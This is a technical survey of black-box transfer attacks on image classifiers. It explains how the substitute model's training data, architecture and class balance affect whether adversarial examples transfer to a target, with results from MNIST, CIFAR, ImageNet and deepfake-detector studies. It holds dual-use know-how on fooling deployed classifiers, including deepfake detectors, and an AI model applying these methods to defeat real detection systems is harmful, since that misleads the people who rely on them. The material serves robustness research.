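# How a substitute model's training data affects the transfer of black-box adversarial attacks

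## What a substitute model is and what the attacker can see

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a handwritten digit to one of the numerals 0 to 9, or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from a large set of labelled pictures, called the training data. They are accurate on ordinary pictures, but a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example.

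Many adversarial examples that fool one network also fool another that was not used to make them. This property, called transferability, gives an attacker a way to attack a classifier whose internals they cannot see. The attacker trains their own classifier, the substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the classifier they want to fool, the target model. (Many papers call the substitute the "surrogate" and the target the "victim.") The attacker controls the substitute but not the target, and much of the substitute's behavior depends on its training data.

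### Inputs, budgets and goals

A classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and computes a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. T(x) is the target's answer and S(x) is the substitute's. The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs where its answer switches from one class to another.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss J(x, y), which grows as the network gives the correct label y of an image x a lower probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Anyone who has the weights can compute this gradient quickly. An attacker without the target's weights cannot, so they use the gradient of a substitute model instead.

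The altered image x′ must stay close to the original. The perturbation budget ε sets how close, in a stated measure of distance or norm. Under the L∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single pixel value; under the L2 norm it caps the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε to at most 16 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, because people see such changes as slight noise if they see them at all. An attack can then have either of two goals:

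Non-targeted: T(x′) ≠ y, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Targeted: T(x′) = t for one chosen wrong label t, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Any example that meets the targeted goal also meets the non-targeted one, but the reverse is not always true. The difference is large when there are many classes. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that a non-targeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another, so they also tried a targeted attack aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The attack success rate is the share of crafted examples that achieve the goal on the target model.

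### The attack step by step

The attacker first collects inputs, which may be real images of the kind the target was trained on, other real images, or computer-generated images. Each input needs a label, which can come from an existing dataset or from the target, if the attacker can submit the image and record the output. The attacker trains the substitute on these labelled inputs, then takes some correctly classified images and runs a standard attack algorithm against the substitute, using its weights and gradients. Finally, they submit the altered images to the target and count how many succeed. Crafting the perturbations requires no contact with the target, so any information they capture about it must come from the substitute's data, labels or design.

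In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target and needs no substitute. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge, but what they can observe varies. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest that Google Brain organised in 2017, separates attackers who may query the target from those who may not. Without queries, the attacker must find labels elsewhere and rely on two models of the same task making the same mistakes. An attacker who may query the target can choose inputs to learn about its decision boundary, up to a limit called the query budget.

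Under probability access, the target returns its full list of class probabilities; under label-only access, it returns only the top label. Suppose the target labels one image a 7 with probability 0.51 and another a 7 with probability 0.99. A label-only attacker sees the same answer for both, although the first image is much more likely to lie near a boundary. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks that use the probabilities score-based and attacks that use only the label decision-based. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) defines an intermediate, partial-information setting, in which the attacker sees scores for only a few top classes.

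An attacker who can query the target can also search for each adversarial example on it directly, without a substitute, by altering one image repeatedly and observing the response. A substitute attack needs queries only for training and can then craft any number of examples without more, whereas a direct attack needs new queries for every image. According to NIST, recent direct attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An early substitute attack, described below, used 6,400. At 1,000 queries per image, a direct attack would exceed that total on its seventh image. The two figures come from different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it explains why direct attacks suit an attacker who needs a handful of examples and substitutes suit one who needs thousands.

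### Four standard algorithms and five datasets

Four algorithms for crafting the examples recur throughout this literature, and all of them need gradients. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It moves every pixel by ε, in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss:

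x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The reasoning behind it starts from a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. Changing every input by ε, with signs matched to the weights, shifts the output by εmn. An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to work on them too.

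The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the image back to within ε of the original after each step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), generally credited to Madry and colleagues, usually means BIM started from a random point within ε of the original. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark for testing defences. The C&W attack, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays high until the network gives the wanted wrong label. The attack can also be set to look for examples that the network mislabels with high confidence, and Carlini and Wagner found that these examples transferred from an undefended network to a defended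 one.

An attack algorithm that does better on the substitute does not necessarily do better on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, crafted examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-16, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and BIM fooled it 99.6% of the time, but on VGG-16 FGSM succeeded more often, at 54.6% against 36.5% for BIM. The usual explanation is that BIM's many small steps fit the perturbation to quirks of one network that another does not share. To isolate the effect of training data, a study has to hold the algorithm fixed.

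The datasets range from very easy to fairly hard. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in 10 classes, and CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is the standard large-scale test. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes and smaller pictures, which makes it convenient for experiments that train many models.

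### How the substitute's data became a choice

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which also reports the first experiment on training data and transfer. They split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images each. They trained a small network and a larger one on the first half, and another network of the small design on the second half. For each network, they altered the test images just enough to fool it every time, then fed the altered images to the other two networks.

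At this minimal size few examples transferred. Those made for the small first-half network fooled the larger network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and the network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time, where random noise of similar size produced 2.4% errors. Szegedy and colleagues then scaled the changes up by about 40% on average, which gave these error rates:

| Examples crafted on | Small network, first half | Larger network, first half | Small network, second half |
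|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, first half | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Larger network, first half | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Small network, second half | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Changing the architecture while keeping the same training data barely reduced the number of successful attacks, but changing the data while keeping the same architecture reduced it by more than half. Even when the models were trained on disjoint data, the adversarial examples caused far more errors than noise did. The experiment used three small networks on the easiest of the datasets, and both halves of the data came from the same source. It therefore tested an attacker who has different images of the same kind, but not one whose images are of another kind.

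In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the labels the target outputs, doesn't know its design, and has to build a training set without a large dataset. Their target was a digit classifier that they had trained on 50,000 MNIST images through MetaMind, an online service. It classified about 95% of clean images correctly. They started one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits that they drew by hand on a laptop trackpad. They expanded each set over several rounds by shifting existing images in directions that changed the substitute's output (Jacobian-based augmentation) and using the target to label the results. The hand-drawn set grew to 6,400 images.

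With FGSM at ε = 0.3, a large perturbation budget for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the target misclassified 84.24% of the examples from the MNIST-based substitute and 78.72% of those from the hand-drawn one. The attack therefore worked almost as well without images from the target's own source. The gap of five and a half points is hard to interpret, since the hand-drawn set was smaller as well as different. But when Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. They thought this was probably because noise does not represent the inputs the target handles.

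The paper also reported that the substitute's architecture had limited impact, but across the nine architectures it tested at ε = 0.4, transfer ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the highest rate came from a copy of the target's architecture. Training data was therefore not the only factor that mattered. The paper did establish that an attacker can design the substitute's training set instead of relying on an existing one.

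### The question and four answers to it

Transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors, according to the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues. The question is how much of that variation the substitute's training data accounts for, and which data works best for an attacker.

One approach is to train the substitute on data like the target's, on the theory that models trained on similar images rely on similar features and so share weaknesses. Another is to use broad and varied data, so that the substitute matches the target over more of the input space and all of its classes, even if no single image resembles the target's training images. A third is to concentrate the data near the decision boundary, since an adversarial example has to cross it and queries there give the most information about its location. Some researchers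 hold that the data matters mainly through its effect on the substitute's smoothness and gradients, so that a less faithful copy with better-directed gradients can beat a more faithful one.

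## How training data shapes the attacks a substitute produces

All four approaches depend on the same geometry. An attack on the substitute moves an image in a direction set by the substitute's weights, and it fools the target only if that movement also takes the image across the target's decision boundary. How far the image moves towards that boundary depends on the angle between the attack's direction and the most direct route to the boundary. The substitute's training data helps determine this angle. The calculation is exact for the simplest classifiers and approximate for neural networks.

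### The margin formula

Suppose a target model sorts images into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of w·x, a weighted sum of the pixel values x, where the weight vector w has length 1. The target's decision boundary is the flat surface where w·x = 0, and a correctly classified image lies at a distance m = y(w·x), called the margin, from that surface. The substitute classifies images by the sign of v·x, where v is a unit vector at an angle θ to w.

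The strongest attack of L2 length ε on the substitute moves the image straight towards the substitute's boundary, which gives x′ = x − εyv. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so the target's margin becomes

y(w·x′) = m − ε(w·v) = m − ε cos θ

The attack transfers only if ε cos θ > m, a condition that does not include the substitute's accuracy. With a perfect copy of the target, cos θ = 1 and any budget above m is enough. A substitute at 60 degrees to the target needs a budget above 2m, and one at 90 degrees fails at every budget. A random direction is nearly as bad, because in n dimensions its cosine with w is typically about 1/√n in size, or roughly 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers). This is why random noise caused so few errors in the MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues.

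### An example of narrow data

Suppose the target's weights are w = (0.6, 0.8), so it relies on both input coordinates, and somewhat more on the second. The attacker's training inputs all have the form (a, 0), so only the first coordinate varies. The target labels each input by the sign of 0.6a, which is the sign of a. The attacker starts a linear substitute at v = (0, 0) and trains it by gradient descent. Every update is a multiple of some training input, so the second weight stays at zero. Rescaled to length 1, the trained weights are v = (1, 0), and the substitute agrees with the target on every training input.

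Suppose an attack with ε = 0.8 is made on the image x = (1, 0), where the target's margin is 0.6. The cosine between v and w is also 0.6, so the attack lowers the margin by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.12, and fails. An attack from a substitute with v = w would lower the margin by 0.8, to −0.2, and succeed.

In this case the attacker gets a warning, because the altered image does not fool the substitute either. At x = (0.5, 0.6), the same attack appears to succeed because it lowers the substitute's margin from 0.5 to −0.3, but the target's margin falls only from 0.78 to 0.30. If v had equaled w, the target's margin would have fallen to −0.02.

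The two classifiers agreed on 100% of the training inputs, and adding more inputs of the same kind would not have changed that. On inputs spread evenly over all directions in the plane, they disagree about 30% of the time (the angle between them, 53 degrees, divided by 180). One well-chosen input, (0.5, −0.6), exposes the difference, because the target labels it −1 and the substitute labels it +1. Any linear substitute that fits this input as well as the others must have a cosine above 0.8 with the target, and the attack at (1, 0) needs a cosine of only 0.75 to transfer.

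Agreement on narrow data therefore leaves the gradient unconstrained in directions where the data never varied, so the gradient there depends on the starting weights and the training procedure. Something similar happens with real images. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in every picture, so the data doesn't constrain a fully connected network's weights on them. In photographs every pixel varies, but neighbouring pixels mostly vary together, and many of the pixel combinations an attack can use rarely occur in the training set.

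### From linear models to neural networks

A neural network has no single weight vector. Its gradient plays the same role, but the gradient differs from image to image. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, made the connection with a first-order expansion, which treats the target's loss as a straight slope around the image. Write J_T for the target's loss and J_S for the substitute's, and let δ be the change to the image:

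J_T(x + δ) ≈ J_T(x) + δ·∇J_T(x)

Under the same approximation, the best L2 attack on the substitute takes a step of length ε along the substitute's gradient. Putting that step into the expansion gives

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε ‖∇J_T(x)‖ cos θ(x)

where θ(x) is the angle between the two models' gradients at x. An attacker with full access to the target would achieve ε ‖∇J_T(x)‖. The cosine is thus the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer, and researchers call it gradient alignment.

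The approximation is good for small steps, or for larger ones if the loss has little curvature. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that resist transfer, gives a bound on the error. If a model is β-smooth, meaning that its loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the approximation is off by at most βε²/2 for a perturbation budget of ε. Doubling the budget doubles the first-order gain but quadruples the error bound. For example, if the target's gradient has length 1, the alignment is 0.2 and β is 0.4, then at ε = 1 the expected gain is 0.2 and curvature could cancel all of it.

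Curvature can also help the attacker. *TRS* points out that two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries that lie arbitrarily close together, so low alignment alone does not rule out transfer, but low alignment between smooth models does. The paper also proves a lower bound on the probability of transfer, roughly C − k√(1 − A), where C and k are positive and A is the lowest alignment at any input. C shrinks as either model makes more errors on clean images. Because A is a worst case, the bound is more useful for explaining the direction of the effect than for predicting a success rate.

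A multi-step attack uses a different gradient at each step, so alignment at the original image may not predict alignment along the rest of the path. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) tested this on eight pairs of ImageNet models, using an attack that randomly resizes the image at each step. In all eight pairs, alignment averaged along the attack's path was weakly associated with whether resizing helped or hurt the attack on a given image, while alignment at the original image showed no such association in any pair.

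Most studies still average the cosine over a set of clean images. *RobustBlack* (2024) did so for 1,000 ImageNet images and found that targets trained to resist attacks align better with substitutes trained the same way than with ordinary ones, even across very different architectures and sizes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) identifies a weakness in using the measure for such models, which is that it treats every pixel as an active contributor even though a robust classifier's gradient is close to zero at many pixels. The measure also requires the target's gradients, which a black-box attacker does not have, so it is useful for explaining results after the fact.

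### Three quantities that govern transfer

Demontis and colleagues derived three quantities from this analysis. The size of the target's input gradient, ‖∇J_T(x)‖, measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack, regardless of the substitute. Gradient alignment measures how well the substitute matches the target. The variability of the substitute's loss is the variance of J_S at a given image when the attacker retrains the substitute on fresh samples from the same source.

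Variability is the quantity most directly tied to training data. An attack increases the substitute's loss until it reaches a peak. If that peak exists only because of the particular training images, there is no reason to expect another model to have a peak in the same place, even if both models have the same design and their data come from the same source. This may be why transfer dropped in the split-MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues.

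Demontis and colleagues tested the three quantities on MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained targets on 5,900 images and substitutes on 5,900 different ones, without querying the target for labels, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used six kinds of classifier, from linear models to small neural networks and random forests, each with weak and strong regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training. For each kind that they could attack directly, the strongly regularised target had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. The strongly regularised substitutes had less variable losses, and their adversarial examples transferred better on average. Alignment correlated with the ratio of black-box to white-box error, as expected from the formula.

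They then cut the substitutes' training data to 20%, or 1,180 images. The attacks from strongly regularised substitutes transferred about as well as before. For this task, a small sample from the right source was enough, provided the substitute did not overfit it. The task was easy, with two classes of digit, and the neural networks had only two 50-unit layers. The pattern held in a second test, on Android malware, but neither task resembles classifying photographs into a thousand classes.

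Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, confirmed on deeper networks that smoothness and alignment both matter, but found that improving one can worsen the other. Less smooth substitutes often outperformed smoother ones on CIFAR-10, but the reverse was true on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The earlier advice to choose the most regularised substitute is therefore not a safe rule.

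To explain poor alignment, they hypothesised that a substitute aligns less well with the target if it is trained on a sufficiently different distribution of images and labels than if it is trained on the same one. To test this, they shifted the substitute's training distribution with four common data augmentation methods. Cutout blanks out part of each image. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Label smoothing leaves the images unchanged and moves some of each label's probability to the other classes. The table gives the success rates of attacks from CIFAR-10 substitutes on a VGG-16 target, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and each method at its weakest and strongest settings.

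| Substitute's training data | Non-targeted, weakest | Non-targeted, strongest | Targeted, weakest | Targeted, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 71.9% | 53.1% | 30.7% | 13.6% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 27.6% | 13.8% | 5.0% |
| CutMix | 37.6% | 15.7% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Label smoothing | 44.8% | 46.8% | 9.0% | 12.8% |

Without augmentation, the rates were 71.4% for non-targeted attacks and 32.7% for targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, all four augmentation methods lowered gradient alignment. Cutout lowered it the least. It is the only one of the four that leaves the labels unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that altered labels may do more harm than altered images.

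The success rates alone do not prove the hypothesis, because Cutout, Mixup and CutMix also mostly made the CIFAR-10 substitutes less smooth. Label smoothing provides clearer evidence because it made the substitutes smoother, which should have helped the attacks, but they still did much worse. All of these shifts are artificial alterations of one dataset, so the results are only indirect evidence about the different kind of shift an attacker faces when gathering photographs from elsewhere.

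### How close the boundaries lie

Gradients describe a classifier's behaviour near one image. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured decision boundaries directly. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST. They then recorded how far they could move from each test image in a straight line before a model's prediction changed, using three directions: towards an adversarial example, the nearest image of another class, and a random input.

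For most pairs of models, the gap between the two decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either of them, in all three directions. Between two neural networks, the first boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, and the gap to the other network's boundary was 0.32. A perturbation of about 1.96, only modestly past the first boundary, would thus cross both on average, and the attacks had a budget of 5. The gaps were much larger, however, when the support vector machine served as the substitute.

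With a large budget, attacks can also succeed when the substitute is badly aligned. Tramèr and colleagues proved that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with a given gradient. By the margin formula, when the budget is five times the margin, any direction with a cosine above 0.2 succeeds, and nearly 25 perpendicular directions can meet that condition. On two fully connected MNIST networks, they found about 44 such directions per image that fooled the substitute, of which about 25 also fooled the target. The room for error was much smaller for two convolutional networks, the type used for most image tasks, where the figures were about 15 and 2.

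One of their attacks uses no substitute model. They computed the average image of the MNIST 3s and of the 7s, then shifted every test image by a length of 4 along the difference between the two averages. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The attack worked because every accurate linear or quadratic model they found for this task had weights partly aligned with that direction. For simple models, at least, some of what transfers is a property of the dataset that an attacker can compute without training anything. The convolutional network resisted better because its internal features did not preserve the direction.

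Tramèr and colleagues showed by counterexample that two accurate but fragile models need not share adversarial examples. They again took 3s and 7s, on which attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. Neither pixel is informative alone, so the linear model cannot use the pattern, but the product of the two pixels identifies the class perfectly and the quadratic model relies on it. Both models remained easy to attack, but flipping the sign of the product fooled only the quadratic model, and the standard attack on the linear model did not transfer to the quadratic one.

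The two models had identical training data, so sharing data is not enough for attacks to transfer, since models may rely on different patterns in that data. The paper also describes a thought experiment in which two models each learn from a separate half of the input features. An attack tailored to one will fail against the other, but an attack crafted on a model that has learned from all the features should transfer to both.

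### Fragile features that models share

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained networks share weaknesses because those weaknesses are real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes labelled ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label y, meaning that the average of y·f(x) over images x is positive. It is robust if the correlation stays positive after an adversary changes each image within the budget. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a tiny change can reverse its value. Training rewards whatever predicts the label, so networks learn these features along with the ones people use. Two networks trained on samples from the same source tend to learn similar non-robust features, and an attack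 that reverses them in one network will reverse them in the other.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a wrong class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. When they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, it still scored 43.7%. The network could only have learned to identify the correct classes from the perturbations.

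In a further experiment on transfer, five architectures were trained on the relabelled dataset, which was made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from the perturbations, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This matches the theory's prediction, though five architectures are a small sample.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) was the main reply. Nakkiran searched for CIFAR-10 perturbations that pushed one network towards a chosen wrong class while ten other networks still classified the image correctly. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the original network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on relabelled versions of Nakkiran's examples scored only 2.5% on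 ordinary test images, so the perturbations contained no useful features. To show how such flaws can arise, he also trained a network on 10,000 almost uniformly black or white images, a tenth of them mislabelled. A classifier for this task can withstand pixel changes of 0.9, but fitting the wrong labels made the network so irregular that a change of 0.01 changed its prediction on nearly every test image.

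Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. Both sides agree that the new examples strengthen the case about transfer, since these examples do not use features and failed to transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that do not use features "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. A substitute has both kinds of weakness, but the ones useful to an attacker come from patterns the target also learned, and a substitute cannot learn a pattern that is missing from its training data.

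A different set of images may contain the same fragile patterns as the target's training data, depending on what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns entangled with the visible content of a class from artefacts of one dataset that are unrelated to that content. Entangled patterns should appear in any collection that shows the same objects, whereas an artefact may exist only in the target's own data. The paper argues that many non-robust features are entangled, which would help an attacker who has images of the right classes but not the target's training images.

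Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) are less hopeful in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*. They argue that models trained on the same data come to represent it similarly, which would explain both transfer and gradient alignment, and that models whose class lists only partly overlap represent even their shared classes differently. They support this with an intuitive argument and some maps of the image regions each model relies on, so the claim is plausible rather than established. Their survey of earlier evaluations is more convincing. The substitute and the target had overlapping training data for nearly all of the 18 attack methods they tabulated, and the same class labels for all 18. High transfer rates from such tests may partly reflect knowledge that a real black-box attacker would not have.

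## The case for data that resembles the target's

If attacks transfer mainly because models trained on the same source learn the same fragile patterns, an attacker should match the target's training data as closely as possible. Any difference in the source of the images, the list of classes, or the proportions of those classes should then make the attack somewhat less successful.

There is reason to expect attacks to transfer less well when the substitute's training data differs from the target's in source, classes or class proportions. Photographs from another source differ in framing, lighting and compression, and a network can use these differences to predict labels. The list of classes determines which distinctions a network has to learn. For example, a vehicle classifier depends on features such as wheels, which a classifier of cats and dogs doesn't need to detect. Class proportions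 influence where the decision boundary lies, so a network trained on four dogs for every cat will tend to label an ambiguous animal a dog.

### Images from a different source

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) tests attacks when the substitute and target match or differ in dataset source, model architecture and balance, the three factors behind the acronym. Their combinations give eight cases.

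They collected separate sets of images from Bing and Google for three two-class tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). After removing duplicates and checking the pictures by hand, they kept 10,000 images per task from each search engine. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 networks on each set at four levels of class balance, making 72 models in all. They then ran seven attack algorithms with each model as the substitute and tested the results against every model for the same task. With six simple edits that need no substitute, such as blurring, there were 12,960 tests in total.

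Architecture made the clearest difference. The attacks generally did best in the four of eight cases where the substitute and target had the same architecture, although in two of those they were trained on images from different search engines. When the architectures differed, most attacks nearly failed. The strongest algorithm, a version of FGSM designed to transfer called TIFGSM, fooled men-or-women targets almost every time in four of the eight cases. A simple edit beat an attack algorithm in 23% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task.

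Alecci and colleagues conclude that generating one's own data can reduce transfer, but their test of data source does not measure the reduction. It compares two mismatched pairings, Bing-trained substitutes against Google-trained targets and the reverse, with the classes split 20% to 80%. In the men-or-women task, attacks on the Google-trained targets succeeded more often. In the cats-or-dogs task, the two distributions of success rates almost coincided, although the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The Google-trained men-or-women classifiers were also less accurate at this class balance, so they may have been easier to fool. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.82 to 0.89, against 0.85 to 0.92 for the Bing-trained ones. The paper plots success rates in all eight cases but does not report the average loss from a change of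 source.

Two features of the design may also have hidden such a loss. Alecci and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and perturbations that large can make up for poor alignment. They also fine-tuned networks already trained on other images, so two models with the same architecture probably started from the same weights and shared most of their training data, even if the rest came from different search engines.

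*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied the scheme to deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. All the detectors were trained on the FaceForensics++ collection. With a budget of 9/255, PGD attacks made on one detector succeeded against a different one 89.8% of the time on images from FaceForensics++ and 66.7% of the time on images from another collection, Celeb-DF-V2. Only the attacked images changed between these two results, and success also fell, from 99.6% to 65.1%, when the substitute and the target were the same model. The experiment shows that attacks work less well on unfamiliar images, but it does not test how the attacker should train a substitute.

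Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) made a much better controlled measurement in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fakes. Pretraining, the initial training on a large general dataset, used either ImageNet or a face-recognition dataset. The sets of fakes contained swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four. The attacks were meant to make detectors classify fakes as real, with a budget of 8/255.

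For each factor, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, while holding the other factors fixed. They used AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and a version of the C&W attack that averages over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and added noise. The table gives the gain in attack success rate, in percentage points, from sharing each factor.

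| Shared by substitute and target | AutoAttack | C&W with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Architecture family, but not exact architecture | 3.73 | 7.12 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Set of fakes used in training | 3.19 | 19.03 |

Training the substitute on the same fakes as the target helped transfer under both attacks, but about six times as much under C&W. Part of the reason may be that AutoAttack had little success for the data to affect, since its transfer rate averaged only 7.21%, against 19.52% for C&W. Mamede and colleagues suggest instead that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity between models, but they did not test this by measuring gradients or internal features.

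The pretraining result widens the meaning of "the target's data" to include the data used for pretraining. An attacker who downloads the same public pretrained network as the target's owner has already reproduced much of the target's training, even without any of the images used to fine-tune it. But overlapping data was not enough to ensure high transfer. Under C&W, transfer between detectors trained on edited faces and detectors trained on all four kinds was only 13% to 14%, although the larger set contains the edited faces. Each detector was trained only once, so the study cannot separate these effects from variation between runs. Switching from swapped to synthetic faces also changes what the detector must recognise, which may affect transfer more than taking similar photographs from a different website.

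### Different class proportions

The effect of class balance is easiest to see in an ideal classifier that estimates probabilities correctly. By Bayes' rule, its preference for "dog" over "cat" on a picture x is

log [P(dog | x) / P(cat | x)] = log [P(x | dog) / P(x | cat)] + log [P(dog) / P(cat)]

Only the last term depends on the class proportions in the training data. It is 0 when the classes are equally common and log 4, about 1.39, when 20% of the pictures are cats and 80% are dogs. With that 20/80 split, a picture that fits both classes equally well gets a dog probability of 80% instead of 50%.

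This extra term is the same for every picture, so it moves the boundary towards the cats without changing the gradient of the preference. In the margin formula, where an attack transfers if ε cos θ > m, the imbalance makes the target's margin m smaller for cats and larger for dogs but doesn't change the angle θ. If real networks behaved this way, transfer would depend heavily on the target's class balance and hardly at all on the substitute's.

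Alecci and colleagues found roughly that pattern with TIFGSM on the men-or-women task, where men were the minority class. Against targets trained at 20/80, attacks on pictures of men worked regardless of the substitute's balance, but they became harder as the target's training data approached 50/50. Getting the 20/80 targets to classify a picture of a woman as a man was extremely difficult. Pictures from the majority class also tended to need larger perturbations, so Alecci and colleagues advise attackers to tune the attack's strength separately for each class.

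They interpret the results as evidence that a mismatch in balance can severely reduce transfer. An imbalanced target's bias towards its majority class would explain the one-sided pattern more simply, since it helps an attacker who starts from the minority class and hinders one who starts from the majority. The substitute's balance may still matter somewhat, because they cut the minority class from 3,500 training images to 875 to reach 20/80, and a network learns less about a class from fewer examples. As with data source, they don't report the average loss in transfer, so the experiment only weakly supports matching the target's proportions.

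### Different lists of classes

A target's class list is often harder to guess than the type of image it classifies. Antivirus products, for instance, divide malicious programs into families in very different ways.

To avoid the overlap they had found in earlier evaluations, Jalwana and colleagues scraped about 2 million pictures of ImageNet's classes from services such as Flickr and Google. They selected 25 classes, ten of them absent from the target's list, discarded irrelevant pictures by hand, and trained substitutes on about 1,000 images per class. They then trained a generator, a network that outputs perturbations, to fool several substitutes at once. The table shows how many percentage points these perturbations took off the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers, averaged over the targets. For comparison, the last column uses substitutes trained on ImageNet itself. (The paper's text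 gives 25 classes where its table gives 24.)

| Substitutes | Scraped, 2 classes | Scraped, 14 classes | Scraped, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not tested | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not tested | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

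Sharing the target's data and classes gave the best result in every row, but the advantage ranged from about 4 points with three substitutes to almost 11 with the two ResNets. It is impossible to tell how much of this advantage came from using ImageNet's pictures, because the substitutes in the last column also had 1,000 classes instead of 24 and far more training images.

The scraped columns share the same source, so they are better evidence about the number of classes. Going from 2 classes to 24 added 20 points to the drop with three substitutes, but going from 14 to 24 reduced it by 3 points with the two ResNets. The choice of networks mattered as much as the number of classes. At 14 classes, adding ResNet-34 to the group of three raised the drop from 40.33 to 61.02 points. One of the targets was a ResNet-50, which may explain part of that increase.

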